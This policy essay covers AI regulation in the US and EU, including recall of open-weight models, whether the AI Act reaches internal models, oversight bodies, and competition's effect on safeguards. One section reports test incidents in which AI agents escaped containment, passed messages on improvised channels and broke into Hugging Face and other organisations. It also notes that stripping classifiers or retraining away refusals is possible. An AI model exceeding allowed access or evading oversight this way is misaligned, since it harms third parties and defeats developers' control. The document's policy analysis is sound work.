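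The weights are a large file of numbers. At two bytes per number, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the developer, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or stop them. Classifiers like Fable's run alongside a model on the developer's servers, so someone with a copy of the weights can leave the classifiers out. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

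The European Commission could still order the developer of an open-weight model to stop distributing the weights, but it could not get back the copies already downloaded. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, and the developer cannot do any of these to a file on someone else's computer. If 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99.9% of them delete their copies, ten copies remain, and any one of them is enough to put the model back on the internet.

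American export controls have the same problem, and the regulations largely allow for it by exempting software that is already widely available to the public. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that open-weight models have escaped licensing because nobody can contain their distribution once they are published. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues more broadly that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of chips that officials can trace by serial number. That is right about a published file, but the events of June showed that it goes too far for a model on a company's own servers.

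In the Fable case, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Amazon's findings. It belongs to a family whose weights its Chinese developer, Moonshot, has published. Lutnick could remove Fable from the market, but neither he nor the Commission could have removed Kimi.

For an open-weight model, *r* is therefore close to zero, and releasing one untested is worth about −150, the same as if neither government could stop it. The threat of a fine may deter a developer from publishing a dangerous model, at least if the developer has sales in Europe, but a fine imposed after publication only punishes the developer. To prevent the harm, officials have to act before publication. A developer can make this easier by first offering the model on its own servers for a few months, when the model can still be withdrawn, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happens. This precaution works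 only if nobody steals the weights in the meantime, because a stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one.

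## Whether the rules reach unreleased models inside the companies

A developer usually has a new model for months before the public does. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it. Before release, employees test a model, use it in their own work and may use it to help build its successor. Some models are never released. The most capable model is therefore likely to be one that outsiders cannot use, and it may be running with few safeguards because testers want to know what it can do without them.

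A test before release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier. In the worked example, an untested model had an expected loss of 250, all of it after release. Suppose instead a share *s* of that loss occurs while the developer is still building and testing the model. Testing before release is then worth 40 − 250*s*, which falls to zero when *s* is 16%. Above that, it would have been better not to build the model, however good the release test was. Nobody knows the real value of *s*, but the best-known incidents of 2026 all happened during testing.

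### What happened in the tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and cut the test environment off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on that model reached the internet and exchanged messages, although they were supposed to work separately. Without being told to, they then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test they were taking.

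The agents did limited harm. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also got into four accounts on other online services, according to OpenAI (2026). In its first public statement, OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". It found no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The company made the connection the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

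OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message channel and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of what that team had seen. They removed the agents' messages and closed some of the security holes, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

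Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company had searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), says the incidents happened between April and July and attributes them to badly configured test environments.

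According to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins. Those two break-ins might never have come to light if Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet about what it found. A rule that relies on victims to report attacks would have missed them.

### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act has two exemptions that might cover these incidents, both in Article 2:

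- **Article 2(6)** excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if someone developed them specifically and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- **Article 2(8)** excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are "placed on the market or put into service". Such activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

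In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that Article 2(8) probably exempts the July hack because the test was internal and the main model was unreleased. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from a test.

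The wording of the Act strongly supports this reading. Article 2(1) applies the Act to developers who place general-purpose models on the EU market. The wider phrase "putting into service" covers only AI systems, meaning a model together with the software through which people use it. OpenAI did not supply its research model to anyone. The exception for real-world testing probably doesn't help the Commission either, because that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and the model's escape was unplanned.

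Other EU law fills little of the gap. Hacking is a crime throughout the EU, but the offence normally requires intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The main counter-argument is that a developer's duties cover a model's whole life. Article 55 covers risks that arise during development, and the Code of Practice applies the duty to assess them "along the entire model lifecycle", including before a model reaches the market. Recital 97 of the Act's preamble states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A developer may also have to notify the Commission of such a model before its training ends, which suggests that the Act is meant to cover unreleased models.

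Those provisions fit a model headed for the market better than one that will never reach it. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes the question of what a developer owes while developing a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a purely internal model. The preamble helps judges interpret the articles but cannot override them, and a voluntary code cannot extend the law on which it rests.

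Pistillo's own solution depends on how the company uses the model. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's "own use in the Union", so a company that gives an internal system to its engineers in Dublin may have put it into service there. On this view, the Act covers internal use unless the sole purpose is scientific research, and testing before internal use stays exempt. A model that writes a company's commercial software would be covered, but OpenAI's July test probably would not be. Coverage would also depend on where the engineers are, even though an agent in California can break into a computer in France.

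The Commission has a simpler argument in OpenAI's case. One of the models in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the trade association DIGITAL SME points out. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Agents running on Sol reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied private test data into a public dataset. Article 2(8) protects testing only before a model is on the market, so it is hard to see how it covers Sol after 9 July. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards than the one it sold, and that the unreleased model did most of the damage. Even so, this looks like the Commission's strongest argument.

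The Commission has publicly taken a different position. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service.

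Even if a court accepted the Commission's reading, the Act would be a weak precaution at this stage. The AI Office could not act against a developer with poor containment until an agent got out and reached a European victim, whereas a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses has to meet safety standards before anything escapes. The threat of a fine would still give developers a reason to contain their models well, but officials would have no right to inspect the containment beforehand.

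### From first questions to possible investigations

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. It demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say at the time which companies had received the questions.

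She gave more details on 9 October, when she opened a special meeting of the AI Act's Scientific Panel. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her as saying that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one of the questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The same day, she called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, and said the Commission stood ready "to take all necessary steps".

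Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under scrutiny. Both had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, and in November the Commission asked for more. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

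By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which Bloomberg's sources expected that month or in January. Stanciuc reports that the same sources suggested a way to bring a case despite the research exemption, by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This relies on the argument that the rules cover a model's whole life, which an investigation would properly test for the first time. The companies may also argue about dates, because the break-ins happened before the Commission could impose fines.

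OpenAI has behaved as though at least some of these incidents are reportable. Euractiv refers to an earlier report that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. OpenAI also filed a report about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki in the spring and using it to message each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesman confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because such reports are due "without undue delay". Filing a report does not concede that the law applies, because a cautious lawyer would advise filing either way. Another developer's lawyer might not, so other companies may not report similar incidents.

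Küsters sees no clear channel for reporting incidents that happen before release and wants the Commission to create one through guidance or the Code. This would be quicker than waiting for a court to interpret the exemption in Article 2(8), and it would help honest companies that do not know what they have to report. It would not bind a company that thinks the exemption applies.

### Who can check what the developers say

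Almost everything the public knows about the July hack comes from OpenAI, which disclosed the details in stages. On 21 July the company described the break-in at Hugging Face. A week later it added that accounts on four other services were involved. On 26 August it disclosed what its staff had seen in May. There is no sign that OpenAI was hiding anything, and investigations often take time. But an official who had ended an inquiry in July would not have learned that the company had a warning and did not act on it, which is the most useful fact for preventing a repeat.

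Four public bodies might check such an account.

| Body | Can it demand information or access? | What it mostly has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Yes, since August 2026, but lawyers dispute whether this extends to unreleased models | Developers' reports and their answers to its questions |
| Scientific Panel (EU) | Only through the AI Office, which can refuse | Public evidence and whatever the AI Office obtains |
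| CAISI (US) | No; it tests models by agreement | Access that developers grant |
| National Security Agency (US) | No; Executive Order 14409 makes its review voluntary | Access that developers grant, and its own intelligence |

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four but few people to use them. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan counted 36 in the evaluation unit in August, so the total had apparently not grown. Those people have to read the reports of every developer of a model with systemic risk and investigate two of the largest. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can help, and Anthropic has offered it access to its Mythos model, though the company could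 withdraw that offer.

The Scientific Panel adds expertise that the AI Office could not easily hire. The European Commission's list of its 60 members includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped to draft the Code's safety chapter. Members serve two-year terms, and most have academic jobs. At the October meeting, they warned that many incidents may be going unreported, according to Euronews. They met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

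The panel needs a simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert. To request information from a developer, it needs the support of at least a third of its members, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and may refuse it with reasons under the implementing regulation that SpringLex (2025) reproduces. This protects companies' trade secrets, but the experts may have to justify their suspicions before they can see the evidence for them.

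The American bodies have the opposite problem. The National Security Agency probably knows more about hacking than any other organisation in this comparison. Its staff numbers and budget are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much of that expertise it applies to frontier models. But neither it nor CAISI can require a developer to hand over a model. The Commerce Department can pressure a company that refuses, as its export order against Anthropic showed, but that is a blunt way to obtain test results.

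Most American officials who can compel a company to produce documents work elsewhere. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents. These demands work much like subpoenas. California has also served a subpoena, and Alabama opened an investigation in August, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). These officials can find out what a company knew and when, but they are not set up to test a frontier model, and they usually step in after harm has occurred.

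Legal access is also less useful than it seems if officials only test a model, because tests show what it can do and not what it has already done. To learn that, somebody has to search the records of past runs. Suppose that each of Anthropic's three incidents took place in a single, separate run out of 141,000. An inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one incident. For a 95% chance, the inspector would need to read about 89,000.

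Spot checks would therefore almost never catch a rare escape. An inspector would need all the records, plus software to search them, or would have to check that the company's own search was thorough. The AI Office can request these records from a company that the Act covers. The Code's routine reports would almost never contain an escape, because they include only a handful of random examples from each test.

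Outsiders have done some of this work at a developer's invitation. OpenAI asked two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how its models had behaved in July, and they published their own report on the same day as the company's. In October METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI deserves credit for its willingness to be criticised in both reports. Another company could choose not to invite outsiders, and neither US nor EU law would clearly require it to.

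### What OpenAI did without an order

Supporters of light regulation can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after the Hugging Face hack without a regulator ordering them to. The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) records that OpenAI paused some development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks. Anthropic also halted some training for a time.

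OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's new safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually try to find holes in the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Staff write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

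An eleven-day pause is expensive for a company in OpenAI's position, so it is good evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. The review before staff use a model is also stricter than anything in American law, and it covers the stage that the AI Act may miss.

The timing is less reassuring, because another model got through less than four weeks after OpenAI promised, on 26 August, more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. The company may not have finished the work, and this time it evidently noticed sooner. But a halt within 35 seconds helps only if somebody orders it, and in July the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI's alarm went off.

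OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The public can read its description of the new safeguards but has no independent confirmation that they work as described. A company under more financial strain could restart earlier, or never pause, without breaking any US rule specific to AI.

### Reach and verification on each side

On paper, American state law covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. California's SB 53 and New York's law expressly mention internal use, whereas lawyers have to infer from definitions and recitals whether the AI Act covers it. However, SB 53 requires little more than summaries and did not cover the Hugging Face hack, and there is no federal equivalent.

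The EU does better on verification, provided the Act applies, because the AI Office can demand documents and test models itself. California has to rely on a company's summary unless it has grounds for a lawsuit, and Illinois's independent audits are more than a year away.

The American rules cover unreleased models inside the companies but give officials little to check. The European rules would let officials check a great deal, but a court might decide that they don't apply to models still inside the company. Much depends on the planned investigations. If the Commission wins on the broad argument, developers will have to explain to the EU how they contain models that no customer has ever used. If it wins only because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, a company could avoid this obligation in future by keeping released models out of its riskiest tests.

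Aviation rules suggest a way to close the gap. Küsters notes that independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft, so a manufacturer cannot keep a crash secret on the grounds that the aeroplane was a prototype. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to report any escape from a test environment, even if the model was not due for release and nobody was hurt. The rule would not depend on agreement about how dangerous frontier models are. Under it, officials would have learned of OpenAI's warning signs in May, if the staff who saw them had recognised them as such.

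## Whether competition has weakened the safeguards

A rule that makes developers report escapes or delay releases binds only companies within a government's reach, and officials know that developers elsewhere need not follow it. Since 2023, both the United States and the European Union have dropped or postponed safeguards, citing competition. In the two best-known cases, however, a change of president and unfinished technical standards explain more than competition does. The influence of competition is clearest in the developers' own safety promises.

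### How competition can weaken rules or spread them

A government may fear that a strict rule will drive companies to a more lenient country, or give a foreign power the lead in a technology with military uses. Companies can play on both fears when they lobby. If one developer drops a costly safeguard, others may drop it too, because keeping it would put them at a disadvantage.

A large market can instead spread strict rules. David Vogel, the political scientist who thought Europe had overtaken the United States in precaution, also described how California's strict limits on car exhaust spread to other states because carmakers wanted to keep selling in California and did not want to build two versions of every car. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European equivalent the "Brussels effect".

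EU testing rules should also benefit Americans. If a developer tests a model's hacking ability for the European Commission and fixes the flaws it finds, American users get the safer model without a second round of testing. EU limits on release are less likely to carry over to the United States, because a company can block users by country.

Companies have already delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but waited until July to release it in the EU, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed its AI features there, blaming EU competition rules for digital platforms. These decisions make the threat to leave credible. But they all came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models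 applied, so they are poor evidence that safety testing keeps models out of Europe.

A state can also weaken a rule by copying another state's law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on large developers deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had the act rewritten to resemble California's SB 53, so that the leading technology states would share one standard. The rewrite removed the ban, which SB 53 does not contain.

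### The record from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Change | Effect | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 makes developers of the largest models report to the US government | Tighter | Manage AI's risks while promoting innovation |
| January 2025 | Donald Trump revokes the order | Looser | It burdened developers and threatened American leadership |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's safety framework allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Looser | The rival would already have changed the level of risk |
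| May to July 2025 | The House votes to block state AI laws for ten years; the Senate refuses | None | Avoid a patchwork of state rules and stay ahead of China |
| August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin | Tighter | The AI Act's timetable |
| September and December 2025 | California and New York adopt frontier safety laws, followed by Illinois in July 2026 | Tighter | In California and New York, protect the public while Congress has not acted |
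| December 2025 | Trump orders officials to challenge state AI laws | Looser, if the challenges succeed | State rules hold back American companies |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to stop training alone if its safeguards fall behind | Looser | Stopping alone would not help if rivals continued |
| May to June 2026 | The maximum federal review falls from 90 days in a draft order to 30 in the signed one | Looser than the draft | None in the order |
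| June 2026 | The US sets up voluntary review and restricts two Anthropic models | Tighter | Cyberattacks and foreign military use |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones its duties for high-risk AI systems | Looser | Simplify the law and allow time for standards |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | Tighter | The AI Act's timetable |

American federal policy loosened in 2025, despite evidence for tightening it. That year, several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices build biological weapons. Policy tightened only in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown what a model could do to computer systems.

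### The order that Trump revoked

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

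The reporting duty applied while a model was in training, a stage the AI Act may not cover. The duty gave officials no power to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office and revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The White House said the order's requirements would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. Competition was therefore the official reason for the revocation, but probably not the cause. Trump had promised to cancel the order in December 2023, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors, came out on the day of the revocation, too late to have prompted it. Biden had faced the same rivalry with China and kept the order. The change of government is a simpler explanation,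 though the rivalry gave the new government a good argument for keeping its promise.

The revocation may have left the government less prepared when it later wanted to vet models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, quotes Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration. He said that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the necessary experts. Khan is hardly neutral, and he overstates the case, since CAISI grew out of an institute founded under Biden and was able to test GPT-5.6. But two years of compulsory reports would have given CAISI's staff a better basis for comparison than the companies' voluntary disclosures.

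### Attempts to override state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they considered onerous. It cannot repeal state laws, so its effect depends on how courts rule and how much the states want the money.

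Compliance costs are a reasonable concern. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and a small company that had to follow 50 different laws on hiring software might well stop operating in some states. The concern is much weaker for frontier safety laws, because the three state laws are similar and mostly exempt small companies. The House bill also offered no federal safety rule to replace the state laws it would have blocked. Its supporters could not have been concerned only with consistency, so fear of China and pressure from industry seem to explain the bill better.

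The industry has spent money on both lobbying and elections. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs stronger safeguards. In Brussels, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual lobbying spending at €151 million in 2025, a third more than in 2023, though that figure covers lobbying on all digital law, not just AI.

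Spending does not measure influence. The campaign against state laws lost 99–1 in the Senate, which suggests that it had little influence there. Lobbying has probably done more to change the details of bills, such as the revenue threshold in SB 53, which legislators raised to satisfy opponents.

### Europe's postponed duties

The Digital Omnibus for AI, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for AI used in fields such as hiring, credit and policing, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, a delay of one year.

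The law's title gives its purpose as "simplification". The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply. DLA Piper adds that member states have been slow to appoint the authorities that will supervise companies. Without standards or supervisors, the duties would have been hard to meet and enforce.

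Officials were also thinking about competition. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had told the Commission in 2024 that regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. The legal scholar Maior (2025) saw the European debate moving from AI's risks towards its benefits after a summit in Paris in February 2025.

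The choice of which duties to postpone helps to separate the two explanations. The companies wanted relief from the rules for general-purpose models as well as those for high-risk systems. Competition is fiercest in general-purpose models, so fear of falling behind would have given the Commission a strong reason to postpone those rules, but it refused. The Code of Practice, which serves the purpose of a standard for those rules, was ready in July 2025, and both the duties and the Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over some systems built on general-purpose models.

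Unfinished standards therefore explain the pattern of delays better than competition does, although pressure from business probably made a long postponement easier to accept. The delays modestly weaken protection against catastrophic risk, because the high-risk category includes AI that helps keep electricity and water supplies safe. Competition influenced the AI Act itself more clearly, if Ebers is right that France and Germany lobbied for a compute threshold that would spare their own start-ups.

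### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign a draft of Executive Order 14409 on 21 May 2026 but rejected it a few hours before, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

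Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the rest of the order was substantially the same. The usual alternative explanations do not account for this change, because the same president was in office throughout and no missing standard became available in those 12 days. Industry pressure is the most likely cause.

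The cut was not necessarily a mistake, because a longer review also gives a rival more time to overtake the developer. In the worked example, each percentage point of risk that a rival overtakes during the test reduces the value of testing by 2.5. Sixty more days of review would raise that risk by 33 percentage points if a rival were equally likely to release its model on any day in the next 180. This would reduce the value of testing by about 83.

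A longer review might also catch more dangerous models, and each percentage-point drop in the share that the test misses is worth 2. To be worth the delay, the 90-day review would have to catch about 42 more of every 100 dangerous models than the 30-day review, which is a lot to expect from two extra months. If the rival's release could come on any day in the next two years, the figure falls to about ten in 100, which is much more plausible.

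This calculation favours the shorter review because it assumes that an early release would have stopped the rival, which is doubtful, and leaves out anything that hospitals and banks might gain from extra time to prepare. But it also assumes that a bad result would stop the release. The order provides no such power, so extra days would be worth less than the example suggests.

Thirty days may simply have been a compromise between 90 and 14. Maior warns against assuming that a position is right because it lies between two extremes, when only evidence can show whether it is. The order gives no evidence for any particular length. It is mildly reassuring that the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice chose a similar length, though as a minimum.

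### Washington's turn towards review

Even with the shorter period, the June order was a marked change. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach and traces the earlier draft partly to Mythos. Within weeks the government went much further, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuading OpenAI to hold back a third.

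This episode suggests that competition does not always prevail over caution. American developers had the strongest models, and Chinese ones were not far behind, so restricting the leaders risked wasting their advantage. The government did so anyway, at least for a few weeks, because of what it had learned about the models' ability to hack. Khan complained of "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" that would soon hurt companies' profits, PYMNTS reports.

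But rivalry with China was also part of the reason for the restrictions. The commerce secretary cited the fear that foreign military intelligence services would obtain Anthropic's models. Competition between countries can therefore strengthen safeguards that keep a model away from an adversary, such as export controls and protection against theft. It gives governments much less reason to guard against a model that escapes everyone's control, which may help explain why the federal review covers only hacking.

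Some companies had begun to miss Biden's approach, according to PYMNTS, and a trade group that represents several leading developers asked for a formal process to replace decisions about one model at a time. The industry was not simply demanding fewer rules, since companies can plan around even a strict rule if they know what it is.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety frameworks mention competition more openly than any law does. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted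 them.

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, which allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

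In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to stop even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also gave the technical reason that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It replaced the commitment with a promise to publish regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Competition is more clearly the cause of this change than of any other since 2023, because Anthropic itself cited it as a reason.

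The argument for these clauses is that once a rival has released an unsafe model, another one adds little danger. Whether that is true depends on the kind of harm. In the worked example, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If two such models could each cause one independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so the second model would add nine percentage points, almost as much as the first.

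The second model adds no risk only if its risk overlaps completely with the first model's. That is plausible for a criminal who needs a single good hacking tool and does not care who made it, but not for loss of control, because each model is a separate chance for something to go wrong. A careful framework would therefore let a developer match its rivals on some risks but not on others.

A company whose framework allows it to relax a safeguard has not necessarily done so. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn of 2026, while competitors were close behind. Clauses that allow a company to relax safeguards also matter legally, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework contains an exception for competition, the developer's legal duty contains it too.

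### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

An agreement between the United States and China could ease the pressure on both governments and their developers. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

Their September summit in Washington produced more. The White House's fact sheet announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that China's one-page statement also included the channel and a dialogue in November. Both governments had therefore committed in writing, but only to talk. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it was unclear which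 incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An escape like the one from OpenAI in July might not count.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This would be a significant promise, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a written declaration on 19 November. *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists its subjects, including nuclear risk and United Nations reform, and found no new agreement on advanced technology.

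Neither the written nor the spoken commitments limit how quickly a company may train or release a model. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also argued that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

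The incident channel could still be useful. Each side in a prisoner's dilemma has to guess what the other is doing, and a government that hears promptly about an accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. Slowing the race would require much more, including a way for each country to check the other's training runs. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

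### The European push for a global agreement

The European Union wants an agreement that more countries can join. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing" the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other countries (*Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, Euronews, 2026). *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she also planned to bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow down. That offer suits companies that say they would be more careful if their rivals were too.

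Members of the European Parliament gave her plan a mixed reception. Sceptics among them pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). This limits what the Commission can achieve alone, although its control of a large market gives it some influence. The developers' location also makes the proposal easier for Washington to distrust, because Europe would lose little if frontier AI development slowed, and its own companies might gain time to catch up.

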